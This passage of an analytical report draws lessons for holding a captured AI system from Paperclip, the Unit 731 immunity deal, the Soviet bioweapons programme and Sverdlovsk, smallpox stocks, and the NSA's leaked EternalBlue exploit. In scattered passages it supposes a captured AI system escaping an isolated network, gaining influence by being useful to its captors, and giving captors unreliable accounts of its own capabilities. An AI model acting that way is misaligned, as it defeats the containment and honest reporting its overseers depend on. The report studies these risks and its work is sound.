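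It is harder to say what would have happened without the Germans. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957. Its own engineers had designed the rocket, after learning from the V-2 and sending most of their German rocket specialists home. This suggests that the Germans gave a country with good engineers a head start on rockets it could eventually have built without them.

Outside aerospace the gains were much smaller. Hundreds of American investigators and thousands of British ones toured German factories and laboratories to copy whatever might be useful. The Americans were often company experts who spent two or three months in Germany. They wore uniforms, held a nominal rank equivalent to colonel, and could question managers and copy any document.

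Many of the investigators expected to find a country ahead of their own, but O'Reagan found mostly disappointment in their reports and the trade journals of the time. A specialist in high-pressure hydraulics had expected German technology to be far ahead of America's, but found equipment with a much lower safety factor. An army colonel who toured six German military hospitals thought their methods were about 20 years behind. The British office that processed the documents estimated that perhaps 5% of them had real value to industry. German chemical firms did have important processes to copy, but some American experts were disappointed even there, particularly with synthetic rubber.

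The Field Information Agency, Technical (FIAT), which coordinated the American search in Germany, gave a much more flattering account. It told the military government in 1947 that the United States might gain a thousand times what it had spent, though its officials conceded in the same report that American industry had generally seemed far ahead. Historians have since disagreed about the value. John Gimbel revived a Soviet accusation that the Americans and British had taken about $10 billion worth of knowledge, and thought the figure "probably not far from the mark".

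O'Reagan objects that people often base such figures on what the Germans had spent on the research, when a copied document has no value to a company until someone reads, understands and uses it. The Germans also still had the knowledge, so the American gain was not a German loss.

American firms had a motive to belittle what they had seen. The machine tool builders' association, for example, worried that museum displays of captured German tools would make the public think American ones were not as good. But O'Reagan considers this motive a minor factor at most, because so many firms expressed disappointment in so many different publications. That seems right, particularly as the investigators often praised their trips while admitting they had learned little.

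O'Reagan argues in *Taking Nazi Technology* (2019, chapter "High Hopes, Narrow Gains, and Long-Term Lessons") that the American programmes brought narrow gains mainly because much of a technology consists of know-how, the practical skill that engineers learn on the job and seldom write down. Malone quotes an American committee's estimate that by 1947 there were "literally hundreds of tons of undigested data" in storage. Cassidy adds that many American microfilms went unread because they had no index.

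A captured AI model would be more like von Braun than like the microfilm, because its captors could use its skills directly. FIAT's inflated estimate is still a useful warning, because an agency that captures a foreign AI will have a strong incentive to exaggerate its value.

### The bargain with Shiro Ishii

Ishii was a Japanese army surgeon who ran a biological warfare programme in occupied Manchuria. The Congressional Record (1999) describes the large installation he had built in China by the late 1930s, with facilities for breeding germs, prisons for the people he experimented on and a crematorium for their bodies. The main factory had the code name Unit 731. Tsuneishi's *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army’s Biological Warfare Program* uses Japanese military records to document 850 deaths up to 1943. Plague, cholera and epidemic haemorrhagic fever caused the most deaths. Estimates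 from later testimony run to about 3,000. The unit also used germ weapons against Chinese cities, including Ningbo.

American intelligence knew something of this during the war. The National Archives' *Select Documents on Japanese Biological Warfare and Japanese War Crimes* lists wartime reports on Ishii, his research site and the universities and hospitals that supported it. When Americans interviewed the unit's leaders after Japan's surrender, they denied experimenting on people. In early 1947 the Soviet Union asked to question Ishii and some of his colleagues about human experiments. American investigators then interviewed the men again, and they began to talk about the experiments.

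Ishii said he could supply much more data if the Americans gave him and his associates written immunity from prosecution. Two American officials, Edward Wetter and H. I. Stubblefield, assessed the offer that July. *Devil's deal stole justice from dead*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, quotes the conclusion that the data was "of such importance to national security as to far outweigh" the value of a prosecution. *Department of Justice Official Releases* (2017), a post on Valtin's Blog, attributes the same words to Wetter and Stubblefield, citing the journalist John Powell.

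American officials decided against an open trial partly to keep the results from rivals, since a trial would have made them available to every other government. But the secret was already partly out. According to Drea, Bradsher and colleagues (2006), in *Researching Japanese War Crimes Records*, the Soviet army had captured important Unit 731 records in Manchuria in August 1945. In December 1949 the Soviet Union, which would later run a vast biological weapons programme, tried twelve Japanese for biological warfare crimes, six of them from Unit 731, and published the proceedings. Many people in the West dismissed the evidence and the verdicts as products of a Stalinist show trial.

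The Americans also gave the Japanese scientists cash payments and other rewards, according to two memos from July 1947 by Charles Willoughby, the head of intelligence for the American occupation. Tsuneishi found the memos in the US National Archives in 2005, and Reed describes them in *The United States and the Japanese Mengele*.

Ishii may never have received his immunity in writing. State Department officials opposed a formal promise because it might embarrass the United States later, and Drea and colleagues say only that he escaped prosecution "in exchange, apparently" for his information. No American court tried him, and he died at home in 1959. The Allies tried about 5,700 people from the Japanese forces for conventional war crimes and convicted about 4,300 of them. Drea and colleagues call Ishii's case the most obvious and disturbing miscarriage of justice.

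### What the data was worth

Some of what the Americans received survives in the Library of Congress. Drea and colleagues describe three translated reports, on anthrax, glanders and plague, each more than 100 pages long. The reports record how the diseases spread day by day through prisoners' bodies.

American scientists thought they had a bargain. Edwin Hill, of the army's biological warfare laboratory at Camp Detrick in Maryland, reported in December 1947 that the Japanese had spent many millions of dollars and years of work on research that Americans would not do because of their scruples. The United States had paid 250,000 yen (roughly $5,000), which he called "a mere pittance". Hill valued the data by what it had cost to produce, the method O'Reagan criticises in the German case.

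Historians have shown much more clearly what American officials expected from the data than what they got. The Los Angeles Times' *Memos Say U.S. Hid Japanese War Crime* quotes two historians. Sheldon Harris said the authorities at the time believed the data would advance American knowledge of biological warfare. John Dower compared the arrangement to the recruitment of Nazis who "we felt had skills or knowledge" for the Cold War. Neither remark shows that the belief was correct.

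It is hard to point to an American weapon, vaccine or treatment that came from the Unit 731 data. From the mid-1950s the US Army exposed volunteers to diseases including tularaemia, which Ishii's scientists had also studied. This suggests the Japanese results had not answered the army's questions about how these diseases infect people. However, records that are still secret or lost could show more use of the data than the public ones do.

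The Americans also had little way to check the data they were getting. They could not repeat the experiments, and the men describing the results had already lied to them and now depended on their goodwill. Ishii had good reason to make his data sound valuable and to release it slowly. A state that captured an AI system would face a similar difficulty if it had to ask the system about its capabilities.

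### When the buyer judges the danger

In both programmes, people who wanted the asset had a large say in deciding whether it was safe or right to take it. The JIOA recruited the Germans and managed their security files. In Japan, according to Valtin's Blog, staff from Camp Detrick, who stood to use the results, led the debriefing of the Unit 731 scientists.

This kind of conflict of interest can change a decision without anyone lying outright, because hopeful people often misjudge a risk or a value by a factor of two. The made-up system from the start of the report was worth 10 to the state that held it and would do that state 100 of harm if it escaped, so the highest acceptable risk of escape was about 9%. If the true risk is 15%, an impartial office rejects the system. An office that convinces itself that the risk is 7.5% accepts it. So does an office that estimates the risk correctly but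 puts the value at 20 instead of 10, because the limit then rises to 20 / 120, or about 17%.

Wev, the person best placed to know, evidently believed that the original files would have changed the outcome. He asked for new reports because he expected the State and Justice departments to refuse men with the old ones. It is still possible that the conflict of interest made no difference, because Truman's government wanted German scientists badly enough to overrule any independent reviewer.

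His request also shows why a separate body with the power to refuse isn't enough. The State and Justice departments had that power, but they depended on the JIOA for much of their evidence. An official at either department could apply Truman's rule in good faith and still admit someone it was meant to exclude. If an intelligence agency captured an AI system, ran all the tests on it and wrote the summaries, a review board that read only those summaries would be in the same position. To avoid this, the board would need its own access to the system and its own testers.

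The JIOA was largely right to be optimistic about security. The Paperclip recruits did not revive Nazism in America, and von Braun worked for the US government for a quarter of a century without betraying it. Although a recruit's Nazi past was a poor predictor of whether he would spy on his new employers, it was a much better indicator of whether he should be tried, and the JIOA was helping him avoid trial.

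### What officials could do with people

The harm these programmes did was therefore mostly injustice to survivors of the German camps and to the families of Ishii's victims, who had no say in either decision. In the terms of the inequality, the American government counted only a small share, s, of that harm as its own. But the crimes themselves were over, and protecting Ishii did not release a disease, nor did employing Rudolph reopen the factory. The government hardly had to contain these men in the sense that matters for AI, so the cases cannot show how well a state would manage a captured system that might still cause a catastrophe.

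The government also had means of control over the recruits that it would lack with an AI. At first the Germans lived on army bases under escort, without ordinary visas. Many later crossed into Mexico and came straight back so that they could enter legally. They wanted salaries, citizenship and homes for their families, and knew the government could withdraw all of these. It could also prosecute them, a threat Rudolph eventually faced. These controls have no obvious equivalent for a program that needs no salary and can copy itself.

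The recruits did gain influence, which their escorts could not prevent. Library of Social Science argues that von Braun's team recreated its German rocket centre in America and used Cold War rhetoric to promote a space programme with both military and civilian uses. By the mid-1950s, von Braun was explaining space travel to American families on Disney's television programmes. He gained this influence by being useful to the people who held him, and a captured AI system could gain influence the same way without leaving its isolated machine.

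## The Soviet biological weapons programme after the 1972 treaty

Like a rogue AI system, and unlike aircraft or scientists, germs can escape from the people holding them and do harm that nobody ordered. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons. It had just decided to expand its own programme, and it secretly continued it for about twenty years, despite accidents that killed people.

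There is much better evidence about what the Soviet Union built than about why it built it. Most of what outsiders know comes from *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program: A History* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who interviewed former weapons scientists and drew on some Communist Party papers. The files on why Soviet leaders made their decisions are still secret. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) warns that the scientists who talked came from the programme's civilian side and lacked the clearance to know about high-level decisions.

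### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring, retaining or transferring biological weapons. States may still hold germs and toxins for peaceful purposes, such as making vaccines, in quantities that those purposes justify. Countries began signing it on 10 April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain became its depositaries, which keep the official text and receive other countries' ratifications.

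According to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Britain had proposed a stricter treaty that also banned research and provided for on-site verification. The Soviet Union at first opposed a separate treaty on biological weapons but changed its mind in 1971. The two superpowers then removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text. The Soviet government had long resisted foreign inspectors. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and thought them of little military use, so it had less reason to insist on inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

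In any case, inspectors would have struggled to tell vaccine work from weapons work, because both involve growing bacteria in bulk and infecting animals with them. Zilinskas notes that the Soviet Union often ran its offensive and defensive research in the same institutes. An inspector visiting a laboratory that held a captured AI system would have the same difficulty telling whether the laboratory was studying the system to defend against it or to exploit it.

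### Biopreparat

The Soviet programme began in 1928 but was achieving little by the late 1960s. One of its scientists later claimed that the military command had considered closing it. Instead, at the end of 1971, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion. The new programme was to use genetic engineering, which Western scientists were just inventing, to make germs deadlier, hardier and resistant to antibiotics.

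Much of this work went to a new organisation called Biopreparat. It answered to the 15th Directorate of the military's General Staff but was civilian in name. It could pass for part of the Soviet Union's large existing industry that used microbes to produce medicines and food supplements. According to CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, Biopreparat's main task was to manage a top secret project, code-named Ferment, to develop strains that had never existed in nature. The ministries of defence, agriculture and health also had their own facilities.

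Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, plus a testing ground on an island in the Aral Sea. A Strategic Studies Quarterly review of the 2012 history *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* puts the workforce at 65,000. At least seven or eight factories were on standby for a major war with the United States, and within a year of receiving the order, they could together have begun making thousands of tons of germs and toxins.

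The Soviet Union got little military value from the programme. By 1990 it had tested 13 agents and the means of delivering them, but its stockpiles still contained no genetically modified strains. Its delivery systems were sprayers and small bombs carried by aircraft that could reach no part of the United States except Alaska. Leitenberg found no evidence of the biological warheads for intercontinental missiles that others had reported. Because the programme was secret, it also could not deter an enemy.

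### Why the Soviet Union broke the treaty

The explanation Soviet weapons scientists heard at the time was that the Americans were cheating. All the former scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas asked about this had been told so at briefings by the KGB, the Soviet security service. Some thought the briefings a crude appeal to patriotism. When the Soviet health minister visited former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, their conversion to cancer research had hardly begun, and he complained that his visit was superficial. Soviet officials could also claim that the United States had closed its military laboratories and moved the work to universities and companies, which a tour of the empty laboratories could not disprove.

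The FBI and the US Army had encouraged this suspicion by feeding the Soviet Union false information about American weapons research. After November 1969, they used a double agent to report that the United States still had a secret offensive programme. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

It is unclear how much damage the messages did. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that the 2012 history suggested they may have led to the huge expansion of Soviet anthrax work. Two years later Leitenberg concluded from his interviews that they had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both could be right, since false reports might have influenced which germs the Soviet Union worked on without being the reason it had a programme. But Soviet intelligence never found an American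 offensive programme between 1971 and 1992, and this made no apparent difference to the Soviet one. If fear of American cheating had been the main motive, twenty years of finding nothing should have weakened that fear.

Scientists' need for money is probably a better explanation. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the party's ruling Politburo, wanted to catch up with the West. He reportedly said that the party would pay nothing for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas isn't sure the quotation is genuine. But nearly all the former weapons scientists agreed that Ovchinnikov had done more than anyone to win over the leadership, and several said that he had no personal interest in weapons. They may have found it convenient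 to blame a colleague who had died in 1988.

Ovchinnikov also needed a general's support. Yefim Smirnov, who ran the military's biological programme, had colleagues who thought nuclear weapons had made biological weapons unnecessary. He could answer them by pointing to the prospect of genetically engineered American weapons. Military intelligence often exaggerated American capabilities to the General Staff. The General Staff passed the figures to the Politburo and got its projects funded. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, disliked thinking about military questions and left them to the defence ministry. The General Staff may also have wanted biological weapons for a war with China, whose troops had clashed with Soviet forces on the border in 1969.

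The supposed American programme was thus useful to nearly everyone who reported on it. Ovchinnikov could use it to get laboratories, and Smirnov to save his directorate. The Politburo could have refused them, but it depended on the military for its information, much as the State and Justice departments depended on the JIOA's files on German scientists. Those who knew the United States had stopped had little reason to say so. An agency that had captured an AI system could easily end up in the same position, with staff and computers it would lose if anyone showed that its rivals had no such system.

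### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

Sverdlovsk, now called Yekaterinburg, is an industrial city about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. In 1979 it had 1.2 million people and a military microbiology centre, known as Compound 19, that mass-produced germs for weapons. On 2 April that year, anthrax spores escaped from the compound and drifted over the southern part of the city.

Anthrax is a bacterial disease that mainly affects grazing animals. People can catch it through the skin, from infected meat or by breathing in spores, the dormant form in which the bacterium survives outside the body. The inhaled form usually kills within days of the first symptoms unless the patient gets the right antibiotics quickly. It does not spread from person to person.

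The best-known account of the accident's cause comes from Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992. In his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), he wrote that a technician removed a clogged filter from the exhaust of an anthrax-drying machine and left a note that it needed replacing. The supervisor did not copy this into the logbook, so the next shift started the machine with no filter, and no one noticed for hours. Alibek's account is plausible but unconfirmed. He was not there, and he dated the accident to the previous Friday, which does not fit the later evidence about the wind.

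The first known victim fell ill on 4 April. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the military did not tell even the local health authorities what had caused the illness. At least 14 people had died by the end of 10 April, and a laboratory identified anthrax only the next day. The city then responded quickly. Medical teams visited patients' homes and gave their families antibiotics, fire brigades washed down buildings and trees, and clinics vaccinated about 80% of the 59,000 people they considered eligible.

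A prompt warning could have saved many of the victims. They most often fell ill nine or ten days after breathing in the spores, so doctors who knew on 2 April would have had about a week to hand out antibiotics before most of the patients became sick. But telling the doctors would have meant revealing what Compound 19 was making, four years after the treaty banning it came into force. A government that had secretly captured an AI system would have a similar reason to say nothing if the system escaped, even though other countries would need the warning to protect their networks.

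Soviet officials blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat. Posters in Sverdlovsk warned people against eating uninspected meat, and officials at roadblocks confiscated and burned it. The KGB took the hospital and public health records. After the Western press reported the outbreak in 1980, Soviet journals published articles about an epidemic among livestock south of the city.

The story was believable because part of it was true. Anthrax had been present in the region's animals since before the 1917 revolution, and sheep and cows were dying of it that April. Soviet doctors who visited the United States in 1988 described 96 human cases, 79 of them in the gut and 17 on the skin, with 64 deaths. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had been asking for years to visit Sverdlovsk, and several colleagues thought the explanation was plausible but needed more evidence.

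### Tracing the spores

Meselson's team reached Sverdlovsk in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) explains how they worked without the missing records. The Russian government had used KGB files to list 68 dead people whose families were to receive compensation. The researchers checked the names against gravestones, hospital lists and notes from 42 autopsies, and interviewed relatives and survivors. They identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died.

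The autopsies were already evidence against the meat as the source. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) reported Russian pathologists' findings that the victims had inhaled the spores. This meant that the spores had been in the air, but it did not establish where they had come from.

To find the source, the team mapped where each patient had probably been during the day in the first week of April. About nine in ten of those they could place had lived or worked in a narrow strip roughly four kilometres long. It ran from Compound 19, past a neighbouring army base and through a ceramics factory to the southern edge of the city. Ten patients had worked at the factory, nearly three kilometres from the compound, in a single large room where about 450 people made ceramic pipes.

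Five army reservists helped to establish the date. They lived and worked outside the strip but had attended daytime classes at the army base inside it. The classes began on 2 April, so the reservists could not have breathed in the spores there before then.

The researchers then obtained weather records from the city's airport. Between the start of the classes and the first illnesses, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, from four in the morning until seven in the evening. For the rest of the month it came from that direction less than 2% of the time.

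Vets and local officials reported anthrax in animals in six villages south of the city, up to 50 kilometres from the compound. All six lay along the extension of the strip. In the farthest village, Abramovo, seven sheep and a cow died or had to be slaughtered. The first sheep there died on 5 April, three days after the release. The human and animal cases were all in places that had been downwind of a military laboratory on one particular day, which infected meat could hardly explain, even though it could have made both people and animals sick.

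As a final check, the team calculated how a cloud of spores from the compound would have spread in that day's weather, and got a long, narrow plume like the one on their map. They estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped. The range is wide because experiments on monkeys gave different figures for how many spores it takes to kill.

The 66 deaths are a minimum, because the team did no interviews inside Compound 19, where about 5,000 people lived, and the surviving lists may have missed someone. The study also did not establish what had caused the release or what work the compound had been doing. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, had been the Communist Party's chief official in the region in 1979. In May 1992 a newspaper quoted him as saying that the KGB had admitted "our military developments were the cause."

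### Nikolai Ustinov and the Marburg virus

Alibek's memoir also describes a 1988 accident at Vector, a Biopreparat virus institute in Siberia. Nikolai Ustinov, a scientist there, was injecting guinea pigs with Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, when he pricked himself with the syringe. He died within about three weeks.

Scientists took samples of the virus from Ustinov's organs. According to Alibek, they found that it had changed slightly inside his body and was more powerful and more stable than the strain they had been using. The programme replaced its old strain with this one and named it Variant U, after him.

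This story rests largely on Alibek's word. He was senior enough to receive reports of the accident, but he was writing years later in a popular book, where he also claimed that the Soviet Union had prepared missiles with biological warheads. Leitenberg found no evidence for that claim. Zilinskas confirms that the Soviet programme turned Marburg virus into a weapon and found a way to mass-produce it. That makes the story more believable, but it does not show that the weapon came from Ustinov's body or that his strain was deadlier.

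### What the accidents changed

After the Sverdlovsk release, the Soviet Union closed the production plant there and moved its work to Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, without reducing the programme. It had reacted similarly in the late 1930s, when a scientist working on a plague vaccine unknowingly infected himself and travelled to Moscow, where he and two other people died. Officials decided that his institute had endangered the capital and moved it to an island in a lake. In the early 1970s, smallpox virus escaped from an open-air test on an island in the Aral Sea and infected a scientist on a passing research ship. Several people died after the ship reached its home port.

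Moving a laboratory to a remote place can reduce the harm from an escape, H in the inequality (1 − p)V > p·s·H, without making an escape less likely. This was a sensible precaution against anthrax, which stops spreading once the spores have settled. It would reduce the harm from an escaped AI system much less, because a data centre in a desert can have as fast a connection to the rest of the world as one in a capital.

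The Sverdlovsk accident also shows how low s can be. It killed Soviet citizens, including some who lived in Compound 19. But the officials who ran the programme did not answer to voters or courts, and they controlled the records that would have shown what they had done. A state may give little weight even to harm to its own people, particularly when it can hide the cause.

If Alibek's account is true, Ustinov's death made the virus more valuable to the people holding it. In the inequality, a containment failure is only a loss, but with a captured AI system, a failure could also raise V. A system that breaks out of an isolated network has demonstrated the skill that an intelligence agency would most like to use against other people's networks, so the agency might tighten containment and keep the system.

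The pressure to end the Soviet programme came mostly from defectors, not accidents. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major weapons laboratory, fled to Britain and described the programme to British and American officials, who raised it with the Soviet leadership as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, denied that the programme existed, although Politburo documents prove he knew about it. Since 1986 his government had been discussing whether to destroy the stockpiles but keep the rest of the programme, which would have left it able to make new weapons. A state that shut down a captured AI system but kept the weights would be making a similar concession, because it could run the system again.

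Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and promised to end it. Russia agreed that year to let British and American visitors into its military laboratories, but the negotiations over access collapsed in 1996. The three main laboratories were still closed to outsiders twenty years later, and Russia was again saying that it had only ever done defensive research. Leitenberg therefore says that no outsider knows when, or even whether, the programme definitively ended.

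### The smallpox virus that two countries keep legally

States can also hold a dangerous germ openly and with other countries' permission. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared in 1980 that smallpox no longer existed in nature, and laboratories around the world destroyed their samples or gave them up. Since the mid-1980s, the only official stocks of the virus have been in the United States and Russia. The American stock is at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta, and the Russian stock is now at Vector, the institute where Ustinov died.

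WHO originally planned to have both smallpox stocks destroyed in 1993, but the United States and other developed countries pressed for a delay so that research could continue, according to The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox*. Kreeger's *Smallpox Extermination Proposal Stirs Scientists* reports that in September 1994 a ten-member WHO committee agreed unanimously that the danger of an accident or an attack outweighed the value of the research. The stocks were kept despite the committee's recommendation to destroy them.

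In 1999 the World Health Assembly, the meeting of WHO's member states, allowed the United States and Russia to keep the smallpox virus temporarily, until 2002 at the latest according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2001). The Assembly then extended the permission, and in 2007 it asked for a major review of the research before discussing the matter again in 2011. According to Dawn, the 2011 discussion was stormy, with the United States and Russia wanting to keep the stocks and other countries wanting them destroyed. By 2014 the Assembly had put off setting a date for destruction six times, and Donald Henderson, who had led the campaign to eradicate smallpox, told The Independent that the virus should be destroyed.

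In its latest decision, in 2024, the Assembly instead endorsed keeping the virus for research on smallpox and on mpox, a related disease that spread to more than 100 countries in 2022. WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* says the next review will be in 2029, or sooner if necessary.

The scientific case for keeping live smallpox virus is strongest for antiviral drugs. No one has smallpox any more, so researchers cannot try a drug on patients and have to test it against the live virus in the laboratory. In 2019 WHO's advisers judged that this work still required live virus. They saw no need for it in developing safer vaccines, beyond studies already under way, and disagreed about whether diagnostic tests required it. The Soviet Union made smallpox into a weapon, so it is also reasonable to worry that a hidden stock survives somewhere and to want good treatments in case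 it does.

The People's Health Movement, a network of health activists, has repeatedly called for the smallpox stocks to be destroyed. Its *Smallpox eradication* points out that inspectors still find things to improve at both laboratories. It also argues that if the stocks had been destroyed in 1996, nobody could have rebuilt the virus from its genetic sequence, because nobody had sequenced it by then. This is wrong, since American and Russian scientists had published sequences a few years earlier. Those sequences weaken the case for destruction, because destroying the stocks would no longer guarantee that smallpox was gone. They also weaken the case for retention, because a country that destroyed its samples might still be able to rebuild the virus if it needed it.

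The reasons for the repeated delays would also apply to a captured AI system. Destruction is close to irreversible and another year of storage adds only a little risk, so waiting tends to look sensible each time the question comes up. But the risk accumulates. If the chance of an escape were, for illustration, one in a thousand each year, the total over the 33 years since the first deadline would be about 3%. Because the Assembly only ever considered the next few years, it never had to decide whether 33 years of research was worth that total risk.

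Still, the smallpox arrangement is far safer than the Soviet programme was. The locations of the official stocks are public, WHO must approve the research, and its teams inspect both laboratories about every two years. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists a visit to Vector in November 2025. If the virus escaped from either laboratory, the government responsible would have no illegal programme to hide and much less reason to lie to its own doctors.

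These protections depend on the two countries' cooperation. The United States left WHO on 22 January 2026 (CDC, *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal*, 2026). In March, a group of senators asked the government whether it would still accept WHO's authority over the American stock, and warned that Russia might stop complying if the United States did (letter published by Senator Kaine's office, 2026). The CDC still let the inspectors in that spring, and WHO (2026) reported that they found nothing needing immediate correction.

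## Software weapons that states kept, lost and reused

On 14 April 2017, an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools, according to CERT-EU (2019), the computer security team for the European Union's institutions. The tools apparently came from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks into foreign computers. Within eleven weeks, other people had used some of the tools in two of the most damaging cyberattacks on record.

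Like an AI model, a hacking tool is a file that a thief can copy without removing the original, so the NSA still had its own copy of every stolen tool.

### The flaw that the NSA kept secret

Large programs contain mistakes, and some of these let an outsider take control of the computer. An exploit is a tool that uses such a flaw. If the software's maker learns of the flaw, it can release a correction, or patch, and the exploit stops working on every computer with the patch installed.

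A government that finds a flaw in popular software can keep it secret and use it for spying, or tell the maker so that it can be patched. A patch protects everyone who installs it, including the people the government wants to spy on. This choice is much like the one between capturing and disabling an AI system.

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a reprint of a Washington Post report from May 2017, quotes former NSA employees on its value. One called the intelligence it produced "unreal", and another said that using it "was like fishing with dynamite." Early versions crashed so many target computers that staff nicknamed it EternalBlueScreen, after the blue error screen in Windows. For a time, a senior supervisor had to approve every target.

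The NSA used EternalBlue for more than five years. Its staff knew the exploit was dangerous, and some officials discussed whether to tell Microsoft about the flaw. One former employee said that if a target had noticed the exploit and turned it on the United States, the entire Defense Department would have been vulnerable.

So these officials did not underestimate the harm, H in the inequality for capture. If they made a mistake, it was probably about p, the chance of losing the tool. The NSA had several serious security breaches in those years. Edward Snowden, a contractor, took a huge number of secret documents in 2013. Another contractor, Harold Martin, allegedly took almost the whole library of hacking tools home before the FBI arrested him in 2016. It is unclear whether the Shadow Brokers got their copies from him.

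### WannaCry and NotPetya

The Shadow Brokers first appeared in August 2016, when they released samples of the exploits and offered the rest to the highest bidder. A former official told the Post that the exploits had by then lost much of their intelligence value, so the Obama administration decided the NSA should warn the affected companies. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue as a working exploit that even a novice could use.

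WannaCry struck on 12 May. It encrypted the files on a computer and demanded a ransom for them. Its makers had combined EternalBlue with code that spread the ransomware from machine to machine. It disrupted hospitals in Britain, the interior ministry in Russia and tax offices in Brazil. MPR News' *U.S. says North Korea 'directly responsible' for 'WannaCry' ransomware attack* (2017) gives the total as more than 300,000 computers in 150 countries. Microsoft had released its patch two months earlier, but many people had not installed it.

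NotPetya followed on 27 June. The White House later blamed the Russian military and called the attack part of an effort to destabilise Ukraine. The attackers got in through a Ukrainian accounting program, but the malware spread uncontrolled to dozens of unrelated companies around the world, according to The Maritime Executive's *Six Russian GRU Agents Indicted in Connection With NotPetya Attack*. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) notes that both attacks used tools from the leak. NotPetya could also spread with passwords it collected from infected machines, so it would have done some damage even without the NSA tools.

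Estimates of the damage vary widely. A White House adviser said WannaCry had "cost billions", according to Fortune's *White House Says North Korea Is ‘Directly Responsible’* (2017). The Next Web's *US blames North Korea for global WannaCry cyberattack* (2017) puts the loss at about $4 billion but gives no source. *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021), a technical study for the security company Check Point, mentions only hundreds of millions.

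NotPetya's cost is better documented because large companies reported their losses. The Council on Foreign Relations cited $1.2 billion in losses that companies had reported by late 2017, and expected the real cost to be much higher. Three victims lost nearly $1 billion between them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020). The most commonly repeated total is $10 billion. Part of the gap may come from losses at companies that the malware did not infect. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) found that disruption passed from the victims to their customers and made the initial drop in profits four times as large. None of these estimates separates the damage caused by the leaked tools from the damage that would have happened without them.

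Most of the damage was outside the United States. WannaCry largely spared American computers, and the security firm ESET estimated that 80% of NotPetya's damage was in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). But American companies also had losses, including $300 million that the drug maker Merck reported for a single quarter.

While the NSA was using EternalBlue, the US military and many other institutions replaced software that was especially vulnerable to it. This lowered s, the share of the harm that would fall on the United States, and made keeping the exploit less risky for the American government, even though hospitals elsewhere were still exposed.

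### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The United States has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), for deciding whether to keep a software flaw or disclose it. The NSA had long made such decisions internally. In 2014 the White House's National Security Council started a new process that also involved other agencies. The government published the VEP charter on 15 November 2017, six months after WannaCry.

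The charter sets up a board with members from ten bodies: the departments of State, Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce, the budget office, the CIA and the office of the Director of National Intelligence. The NSA takes part through the Defense Department and runs the board's secretariat. An agency that discovers a flaw unknown to the public submits it to the others. If they cannot agree, the board votes, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. The board reviews any flaw it has decided to keep each year.

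Its members weigh four kinds of interest. For defence, they consider how widely people use the software, how likely others are to discover the flaw, how much harm it could do and whether users would install a patch. They also consider how useful the flaw is for spying, military operations and police work, and whether another method would work as well. For the last two, they consider how the government's relations with companies and with other countries would suffer if its knowledge of the flaw came out.

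These questions cover V, p and H reasonably well, but they cover s poorly. The charter's questions about other countries are mainly about whether the United States might offend its partners, so a foreign hospital's loss of its patient records counts for much less than it would in a calculation of total harm.

Samir Jain, a former White House cyber official, told the Post that a flaw in widely used software is valuable because it opens more targets, and harmful for the same reason. Suppose a flaw in twice as many computers is worth twice as much to the state and would do twice as much damage if the state lost it. The highest acceptable risk of losing it, V / (V + sH), stays the same, but the expected harm to everyone else doubles. The same would be true of AI systems if their danger and their usefulness grow together, so any future board for captured AI systems could not assume that weighing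 usefulness against risk would rule out the most dangerous ones.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accused governments of stockpiling flaws and compared the loss of the NSA's tools to the US military "having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen", Fortune (2017) reported. Richard Ledgett, who had just retired as the NSA's deputy director, replied that disclosing every flaw would be "unilateral disarmament". Keith Alexander, a former director, said that about 90% of the flaws discovered went to the software's makers. When officials released the charter, one made a similar defence, saying that the government had given up "some really exquisite capabilities" (FCW, *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy*, 2017).

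Ledgett has a point, since other countries would keep looking for flaws whatever the NSA did. Alexander's 90% is less reassuring, because the 10% the agency keeps presumably includes the flaws it finds most useful. A single flaw like the one EternalBlue exploited can do more damage than hundreds of minor ones.

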